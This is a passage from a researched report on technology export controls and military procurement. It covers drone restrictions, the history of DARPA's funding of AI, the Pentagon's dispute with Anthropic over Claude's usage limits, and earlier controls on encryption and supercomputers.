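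China had a quicker effect on one company, Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones. It sanctioned Skydio in October 2024, after the company sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone for several months while it looked for a new supplier. Batteries were a chokepoint for Skydio because it had designed its aircraft around one supplier. Ukraine has hundreds of manufacturers and simpler designs, so for the country as a whole batteries have been more of an expense than a chokepoint.

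### American restrictions on foreign drones

The United States has tried to keep Chinese drones out of its market. In December 2020 the Commerce Department also restricted exports of American parts to DJI, citing the company's alleged role in surveillance in China, but DJI kept its lead. The Defense Department put DJI on its list of Chinese military companies in 2022, and Congress later barred federal agencies from buying its drones. DJI denies being a military company. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the listing. According to Godoy and Freifeld, the appeals court found that the lower court had been wrong to rely only on unclassified evidence.

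The broadest measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Drones contain radio transmitters, so new models need FCC approval before they can be sold in the United States. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of equipment it may not approve. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) gives the official reasons: foreign drones could collect sensitive data, their makers could disable them through software updates, and the country needs its own drone industry for wartime.

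The ban applied to every foreign country, including allies, but only to new models. Owners could keep flying their drones, and shops could keep selling already approved models (FCC fact sheet, 2025). In January 2026 the FCC gave drones and parts on a Pentagon list of approved products an exemption until the end of the year (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components*, 2026). In June it lifted the ban on very cheap toy drones (Werner, *FCC No Longer Fears Chinese Toys, Lifts Ban On Super-Cheap Drones*, 2026).

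The FCC also moved to close gaps. In July it proposed to stop imports and sales of drones it had already approved from nine companies, including XAG, which makes agricultural drones. Flying them would remain legal, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). A few days later, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026) described a plan against firms the commission suspected of relabelling DJI's products. In August the commission proposed to withdraw approval from DJI models with lidar, thermal cameras or spraying equipment. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reported this proposal under a headline that mocked the label "military-grade". Farmers use such drones to spray crops, and rescue teams use thermal cameras to find missing people.

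According to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*, 98.6 percent of respondents opposed the "military-grade" proposal. People who write to a regulator about drones mostly own one, so this is poor evidence of wider opinion. Skydio's response is more telling, because the company stood to gain from a ban on its main competitor but did not fully endorse the proposal. The restrictions are already raising costs for police forces with small budgets that rely on Chinese models, according to Diaz (2026) in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch*.

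These measures may give American manufacturers a protected market in which to grow. But like the restrictions on Chinese lidar, they do not take drones away from anyone else. A group that wants to misuse a drone inside the United States can still use one of the many already there.

### Do cheap drones arm small groups?

The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, in *Power to the People* (2020), argues that open commercial technology gives small groups a capacity for violence that once belonged to states. During the Cold War, governments kept the most dangerous technologies in closed programmes. Today companies compete to make powerful products cheap and easy to use, and violent groups adopt whatever the public buys. She compares this to dynamite, which Alfred Nobel sold for mining and construction and anarchists soon turned into bombs.

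Gilli and Gilli were much less worried about drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argued that advanced military drones are very hard to design and manufacture, and that an army also needs communications, intelligence, trained staff and bases to use them well. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they added that even rifle shots and off-the-shelf software could defeat many of the drones of the time. They therefore expected that drones would neither make wars between countries more likely nor redistribute military power (*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*).

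The two arguments are partly about different machines. Gilli and Gilli were thinking mostly of aircraft like the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk, and they have been largely right about these. Few countries can make anything comparable, and Yemen's Houthi movement has shot down more than a dozen Reapers, which cost about $30 million each. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) makes a related argument about combat, that drones are part of a long contest between hiding and finding, and that an army with good air defences and the skill to conceal itself can resist them.

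The war in Ukraine supports Cronin's argument about access. Volunteers with no defence contracts brought useful drones to the front within days of the invasion, and free software has since been used in major operations. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that ran ArduPilot, a free program that hobbyists began writing about 16 years earlier. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, and satellite images confirmed that about a dozen were destroyed.

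The casualty figures depended on more than access, however. Ukraine has a defence ministry that orders millions of drones, schools that train pilots, a separate drone branch of its armed forces and very large foreign support. The European Union paid it €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on a single day in October 2026, according to Powers. Islamic State had similar aircraft and experienced fighters, but it could not replace its losses at anything close to Ukraine's rate, and its drones delayed the fall of Mosul only briefly, if at all. Gilli and Gilli's emphasis on organisation explains that difference better than Cronin's emphasis on access, and Morgan, who is sympathetic to Cronin, also accepts that training and doctrine matter a great deal.

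Gilli and Gilli were less successful on countermeasures, though they were right that drones are easy to bring down. RUSI's *War in Ukraine* repeats an earlier RUSI estimate that Russian forces were destroying about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month. But an army that receives hundreds of thousands of cheap drones a month can lose most of them and keep attacking. Only around 10 percent of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russian defences have been as effective against expensive weapons. The success rate of GMLRS, an American guided rocket, fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to often about 8 percent in 2025. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* found that Ukraine's long-range drone attacks between June 2022 and January 2025 did severe harm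 to Russia despite the drones' vulnerability to air defence.

The effect on military power is harder to judge, since both sides have drones and copy each other. Small drones have helped Ukraine hold off a larger army that once had far more artillery ammunition. A Ukrainian drone operator, who is not a neutral source, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had achieved "literally nothing" in its spring 2026 offensive. The Latvian intelligence service thinks drones have made a strategic breakthrough less likely for either side. That is a real change in how well a weaker country can defend itself, which Gilli and Gilli did not expect, but it is much smaller than enabling any small group to fight a state.

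A single attack on a crowd or a power station needs much less organisation than a war does, so Gilli and Gilli's argument is less reassuring about such attacks. Export controls are also less useful against them. An army that uses millions of drones a year needs a steady supply of motors and batteries, which export controls can at least make slower and more expensive, but someone who wants five drones can buy them in a shop.

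## Artificial intelligence: from a defence-funded field to a military customer

Artificial intelligence began as a few small projects, which military money turned into an academic field. From the 1960s to the 1990s DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI research. Companies took the lead in the 2010s, and the Pentagon now buys AI models from firms that earn most of their revenue from other customers.

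### ARPA's laboratories

The 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name was privately funded. The Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500, and companies such as IBM covered their own researchers. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, the growth that followed depended largely on public money. The Air Force, through RAND, paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. At MIT, a military-funded laboratory gave John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch machine.

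ARPA, as DARPA was then called, opened a computing office in 1962. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, justified AI research as a key to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. The researchers had much more freedom than this military justification suggests. Project MAC, a large MIT programme to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also built up AI laboratories at Stanford, what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and SRI, a research institute in California.

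These laboratories mostly produced trained people and programming methods. McCarthy's programming language, Lisp, required automatic memory management, which Java and many other languages later adopted. SRI built a mobile robot, Shakey, whose planning methods far outlasted it. Stanford researchers spent almost ten years on DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules using rules that chemists had supplied. NASA funded the start of that project, and DARPA joined later. Such programs, known as expert systems, became commercial products in the 1980s.

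In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. DARPA's managers began asking for progress reports and practical results. After sceptical reviews of the field in Britain and the United States, they also moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI badly. A sponsor that provided most of a field's funding could change its direction within a few years, without any law telling researchers what to study.

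### Speech recognition

In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office, wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers cut this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to this goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, so DARPA's managers disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded, and the agency cancelled the planned second phase.

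The best-known product, Dragon Systems' Naturally Speaking, went on sale in 1997, more than twenty years later. It could take continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Dragon's founders, James and Janet Baker, had moved to Carnegie Mellon as graduate students to work on speech recognition. Most of their colleagues gave the computer rules of English and information about the speaker, but the Bakers used statistics on which sounds and words tend to follow one another. They joined IBM in 1975, where their program took about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon in 1982, and it received the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. Work on the statistical method continued after DARPA's earlier programme ended because the Bakers took it to IBM, which kept paying for research.

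When DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, it fixed the testing problem. Every year it and the National Bureau of Standards gave all participants the same task and compared the results. The National Research Council credits these tests with the rapid adoption of the best techniques, though critics thought the tests narrowed the range of ideas. Groups from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI also took part, so DARPA was helping foreign researchers learn which methods worked. It accepted this in exchange for faster progress.

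### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA announced its largest AI programme of the period in 1983, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. It wanted better machine vision, speech recognition and expert systems, and much faster computers to run them. To interest the armed services, it chose three applications: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army and a system to help the Navy manage battles. About 60 percent of the money went to industry.

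Federal funding for AI research, including the Strategic Computing program, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The National Research Council's breakdown by agency implies that the Defense Department supplied about 84 percent of it in both years, mostly through DARPA.

Contractors had trouble meeting the programme's public milestones. The Army's vehicle could follow a test road at about 20 kilometres per hour by 1987 but was nowhere near useful in battle. New firms sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, until cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed their market. The programme's money did support speech research and Carnegie Mellon's early self-driving vans, and it trained many graduate students. The military's clearest success came soon afterwards from a more modest project, a planning program called DART that helped schedule transport for the Gulf War of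 1990–91. DARPA's director, who had an obvious interest in the claim, later said DART had repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI.

### From CALO to Siri

In 2003 DARPA hired SRI to lead CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. The name also alludes to the Latin word for a soldier's servant, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. DARPA wanted an office assistant that would handle email, meetings and tasks, and learn its user's habits without a programmer writing a rule for each one. SRI coordinated more than 20 universities and companies. The first award was $22 million, and the usual estimate for the full five years is about $150 million, although some accounts apply that figure to a wider DARPA programme that also included a smaller project at Carnegie Mellon.

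SRI set up a separate company, Siri, in December 2007. Its founders were Adam Cheyer, a senior engineer on CALO; Dag Kittlaus, a former Motorola manager; and Tom Gruber, a specialist in how computers represent knowledge. Venture capital firms invested about $24 million in two rounds. In February 2010 the company released a free iPhone app that could book a restaurant or call a taxi in response to a spoken request. Apple bought the company that April. It did not disclose the price, which most press reports put between $150 million and $250 million. In October 2011 Apple built Siri into the iPhone 4S.

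Siri was a spin-off of CALO, but it needed much that CALO had not provided. SRI had also studied mobile assistants for telephone companies, and the app relied on commercial websites to find restaurants and taxis. The speech recognition came from Nuance, another company with roots at SRI, which had itself drawn on DARPA's speech research. Parts of the wider programme also went into an Army system that commanders use to share maps and plans.

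DARPA had no veto over the sale of Siri to Apple. Since 1980, American law has let research institutes such as SRI keep the rights to most inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a free licence to use them. Congress wanted these inventions to reach the market, and in this case they did a little over two years after the Siri company was founded.

### How companies took the lead

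Today's leading models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. The Navy paid for some of the earliest ones in the 1950s. In the 1980s it also supported work on backpropagation, a method of calculating how much each weight contributed to an error so that the program can adjust the weights to reduce the error. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on backpropagation, left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on military money. Canadian public funds then supported him through years when few people thought neural networks were promising.

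In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their three-person company the next year, reportedly for $44 million. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

Universities had long relied on federal agencies, which supplied the vast majority of their computing research funds, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). But large neural networks needed huge amounts of data and computing power, which internet companies already had for other reasons. The cost of developing a leading model now grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Even doubling each year would raise the cost about a thousandfold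 in ten years, and no research agency's budget grows that fast.

Earlier defence funding still contributed to commercial AI. The Air Force had supported Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton's early research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Companies now use this method to train language models. DARPA helped fund work at Stanford on using graphics chips for general calculations. Ian Buck, who led that work, then moved to the chipmaker Nvidia and developed CUDA, the software that made its chips practical for AI research. The Pentagon kept no control over the ideas or the researchers, because the ideas were published and the researchers were free to change jobs.

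According to SCSP (2024), a technology think tank, Pentagon spending on AI is hard to count because agencies do not report it in a standard or timely way. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal year 2025. Stanford University estimates that private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, about 60 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon's figure leaves out secret programmes and some AI inside larger weapons projects, while private investment pays for marketing as well as research. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems together, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, which is still only about an eighth of the private total for 2024. Private spending has kept rising, and in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on data centres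 and other capital projects.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA can still get useful results with much smaller sums. In August 2023 it announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest with $29.5 million in prizes and awards for programs that find and repair security flaws without human help. Teams had to work on real open-source software, which runs much of the internet, hospitals and utilities.

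For the final, the organisers planted flaws in copies of this software. Each team's system had to find a flaw, prove it was real and write a repair that left the rest of the program working. The seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize in August 2025.

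DARPA required the finalists to release their systems publicly, and four did so on the day of the results. It also offered more money to adapt the tools to software that hospitals and utilities use. But the systems depended on language models from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had donated access. DARPA paid for the software that directs a model, tests its answers and rejects bad repairs. Open release suited the goal because volunteers who maintain free software could hardly afford such a tool, but it also means DARPA cannot stop an attacker from using the part that finds flaws.

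### Project Maven and the protest at Google

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings. Google took on at least $9 million of the work and supplied image-recognition software. The company said the purpose was non-offensive and that people would review anything the software flagged.

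In the spring of 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter arguing that the company "should not be in the business of war". They feared that software for sorting video would eventually help choose targets, and about a dozen resigned. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary who had started Maven, replied that the software could save lives and accused Google of double standards because it ran an AI laboratory in China. Google announced in June that it would let the contract expire, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

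The protest led to a change of supplier, but the project continued. Palantir, a data-analysis company that welcomed military work, became a main contractor. In 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion the next year. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. That summer the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

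### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms allowed the Pentagon to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In late 2025, during negotiations over a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

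On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that can force firms to serve defence needs. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events as undisputed.

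A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by the Maryland radio station WFMD, said the department had "no interest" in the prohibited uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a say in lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the two limits only if the military called the company in real time, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department on similar grounds, writing that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

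Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data on Americans. It also said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Michael had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. The court found that Anthropic could do neither once it had handed over the finished model, and that it could not see the military's requests, so the two limits existed only in the contract.

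Two courts then reached opposite results, under different laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the exclusion | A defence procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its public criticism | The Secretary had acted within his authority to weigh the risks |

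The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that Michael emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally listed it as a risk, to say "we are very close here" on a new contract. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) deferred much more to the department. It found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

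On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, Bot Mutiny reported. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

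The claim of sabotage looks weak, since the government backed away from the idea that Anthropic had secret access. The Pentagon's worry about depending on a supplier that disagrees with it is more reasonable, because a commander cannot plan around a contract that may be in dispute. That worry is a reason to end the contract, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do, but it is not a reason for a contractor to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

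### What a customer can control

The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was too small to give it much influence. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic told the court that the government's combined measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Most of the pressure came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers. Even a narrower exclusion can threaten that business. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advised contractors after the September decision to consider whether to drop the company's products entirely.

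Competition gives a customer better leverage. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. That leverage is weaker when one supplier has something its rivals lack. In April 2026, while the administration was defending its measures against Anthropic in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation with the company on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using it.

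A supplier's control also depends on where the model runs. An AI company can cut off customers of its online service, but a military that runs the model on its own systems can ignore the supplier's rules without the supplier knowing. The military still needs the company for the next version. Anthropic improves Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, not through small updates like those for ordinary software, so a customer that forces a supplier out keeps, at best, a model that soon falls behind. The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to make a company hand over an existing model, but compelling good research would be much harder.

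Buying AI also gives the Pentagon no control over who else may have it. Excluding Claude from military systems did not stop Anthropic from selling it to foreign companies, nor could cancelling a contract have done so. The government had to use export law in June 2026 when it wanted to keep Anthropic's two most advanced models from foreigners.

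## Encryption, powerful computers and jet engines: how earlier export controls fared

Long before the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, the United States used export law to keep other advanced technology from its rivals, with very different results. Its controls on encryption largely collapsed in 2000. Its limits on powerful computers stayed in force, but officials raised them almost a thousandfold in ten years. Jet engines were much harder to acquire. China bought, copied and tried to steal foreign engines, but still needed more than thirty years to equip its best fighters with its own.

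### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. After the Second World War nearly all its users were armed forces and governments, so the State Department put every kind of encryption on the US Munitions List, whatever its strength or purpose. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) explain that the munitions rules suited ordinary business badly. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules. A seller needed a separate licence for each export and had to name the final customer, but many manufacturers sold through dealers who didn't know the customer or preferred not to say. Approval took weeks or months. Officials didn't have to consider whether a ban would work, and could refuse a sale even if the buyer could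 easily get the same product elsewhere.

In the 1970s businesses began to link their computers, and they needed encryption too. The government adopted a standard cipher, DES, in 1977 to protect its own sensitive but unclassified information. Around the same time, academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to limit such research and put a secrecy order on one professor's patent application, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). But it never gained general legal control over research or over how Americans used encryption within the United States, and export rules became its main tool.

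Officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by its strength. This worked badly because a bank that transfers a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as an army's.

### The 40-bit limit

Before 1992 the NSA used the munitions rules to block almost all exports of products with encryption, including antivirus software, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). That July the George H. W. Bush administration reached a compromise with the software industry, agreeing to quickly approve products that used either of two RSA Data Security ciphers with keys no longer than 40 bits.

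A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit cipher has 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit cipher, the strength that American browsers offered at home by the late 1990s, has many more:

2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one after another. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit message this way in about a month, too short to protect a company's product plans. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in a thousandth of a second would still need about 10 million billion years to try every 128-bit key.

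The 40-bit limit also had a drawback for the NSA. An agency that intercepts huge numbers of messages has only a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one. It can record every encrypted message if few people use encryption, but if everyone does, even weak encryption hides which messages matter, and the agency would run out of storage recording them all. The NSA therefore had a reason to discourage routine encryption of any strength.

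Export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and a separate, stronger version for Americans cost money and showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many firms therefore sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, did produce both a 40-bit and a 128-bit version. But people copied the strong version to European servers, and others wrote software that switched on the 128-bit encryption already present in the weak version, according to a book from the publisher Packt.

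### PGP and the Bernstein case

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with much longer keys than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether he had illegally exported a munition, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without filing charges or giving a reason.

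Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was part of the reason. MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code, the instructions that programmers write, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The export rules treated this code as a munition on a disk but not in print, and the government did not try to stop the book, presumably because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a later version and compiled it into a working program.

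Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged this distinction in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A district judge ruled for him, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as economists use equations. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to stop that exchange, with no firm deadline and no court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something, so the government could regulate it like other tools.

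The decision is famous but had limited legal force, because the court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after officials said they did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. But in April 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. After that, any licence requirement for published code risked defeat in court.

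### What the delay was worth

The government had also looked for a technical compromise. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which had an 80-bit cipher and a built-in way for officials to read the messages, but few customers wanted it. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption exports from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's looser ones, and over the next two years officials allowed more products with 56-bit keys. In July 1998 a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built for less than $250,000 cracked a 56-bit DES message in under three days, showing how little protection such keys offered.

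On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most of its limits on encryption exports. After one technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers in nearly every country, and could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post free source code online if they notified the government. Exports to countries under embargo were still banned.

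The intelligence agencies could still argue that the controls had succeeded for a long time. Academics had published the essential ideas by the late 1970s, yet in 2000 encryption protected only a tiny share of the world's communications. In the meantime, the NSA could listen to foreign governments, companies and militant groups that used unprotected telephones and email. Because the intelligence gained is secret, outsiders can't weigh it against the harm the controls did.

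But the controls only partly explain the delay. Diffie and Landau point out that encryption was also hard to build into existing networks and brought little benefit until most other people had it. The controls worked best on people who used whatever came with their computer, and were least effective against the most careful opponents, who could download PGP from 1991 onwards.

The export rules also caused harm that became apparent only after they had gone. To allow secure connections between American and foreign computers, programmers had built both strong and deliberately weak "export-grade" options into standard browser and server software. Many servers kept the weak options for years. In 2015 researchers described an attack they called FREAK, in which someone who controls the connection asks the server for an export-grade key, and a browser with a particular flaw accepts that key even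 though the browser had asked for a strong one. The weak key was a 512-bit public-key number, which attackers break by factoring it rather than by guessing keys, so its length isn't comparable with that of a 40-bit cipher key. Breaking it took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

Over a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted such keys. A second attack that year, Logjam, exploited export-grade versions of another key-exchange method, and a third in 2016, DROWN, relied partly on 40-bit ciphers. Programming errors and neglect were also to blame, since administrators could have switched off the old options at any time after 2000, but those options would not have existed without the export rules.

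### Performance limits on computers

Powerful computers looked easier to control than software. In the 1980s there were few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them, according to a study for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Japan, the only other major producer, agreed in 1984 to coordinate its sales with the United States. The two governments wanted to keep supercomputers from countries that might use them to develop nuclear weapons.

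The American rules measured each computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 they also sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India, Israel and about fifty other countries were in the third tier, where the limit was originally lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. The table shows the speed above which sales to civilian buyers in China or Russia needed a licence. Dates from 1999 onwards are when the changes were announced, and some took effect later.

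| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government raised the limit seven times in ten years, by a factor of 974 in total, or about a doubling every year. Otherwise it would have had to license exports of office equipment. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded the 1996 limit.

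Officials mostly set the limits by asking manufacturers what they would soon be selling. In August 2000 the industry expected a machine with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so President Clinton set the limit at 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report from the audit office of Congress, criticised his justification. The law required him to consider every military use up to the new limit, but he discussed only 22 of the 172 that a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified. Forecasts could also be wrong. Officials set the limit of 190,000 on the assumption that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be common, but by mid-2002 only one of ten companies that GAO surveyed had one, IT World Canada reported.

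Enforcement was difficult even for machines above the limit. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial centre in the same town. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the machine went back to the United States that November. China did not let American officials inspect exported computers until 1998. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, though some were of computers too old to still need a licence.

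### How clusters defeated the limits

Export controls on powerful computers became less useful as engineers learned to combine ordinary ones. A large calculation, such as a weather forecast, can often be divided into parts. In a cluster, each computer works on one part and exchanges results with the others over a network. The controls applied to individual machines, so a buyer could import many unrestricted computers and connect them.

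By May 1999 people had built clusters from ordinary parts with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit that Clinton set the following year. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so the ratings of seven to ten of them would add up to 28,000. A real cluster needs more processors than that because they spend some of their time waiting for data from one another, but the parts were cheap and widely available. A research centre in Bangalore had one of these clusters, and another Indian facility, which was on an American list of risky buyers, advertised its own design. GAO quoted a warning from a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

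A cluster was still not a perfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running one was harder than building it. Users without a manufacturer's software had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Some calculations are also hard to split among machines because each step depends on the one before. The controls may therefore have made large calculations slower and less convenient for weapons laboratories in China and Russia, but they did not prevent either country from doing them.

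It is doubtful that this slowed any weapon. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) argued that computer controls can work only under three conditions: important military problems require powerful computers, hostile countries have the skill to use them, and the machines have features that make control practical. The evidence for the first condition was mixed. American engineers had designed the F-22, their most advanced fighter, with a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, which a mass-market processor could easily beat by 2000. The designers of the first atomic bombs had needed only slide rules. Simulating a modern warhead takes a very powerful computer, but it also takes data from real nuclear tests, which only a few countries have. Goodman and colleagues also asked the government which countries had the skill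 to use such computers, and for what purposes, but received few answers.

Manufacturers complained that the limits cost them sales. By the mid-2000s the limits were so high that only the very largest machines needed a licence, so they cost industry little but also stopped little. The United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, about 3 percent of its total exports of such goods. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software to China that year covered only $35 million.

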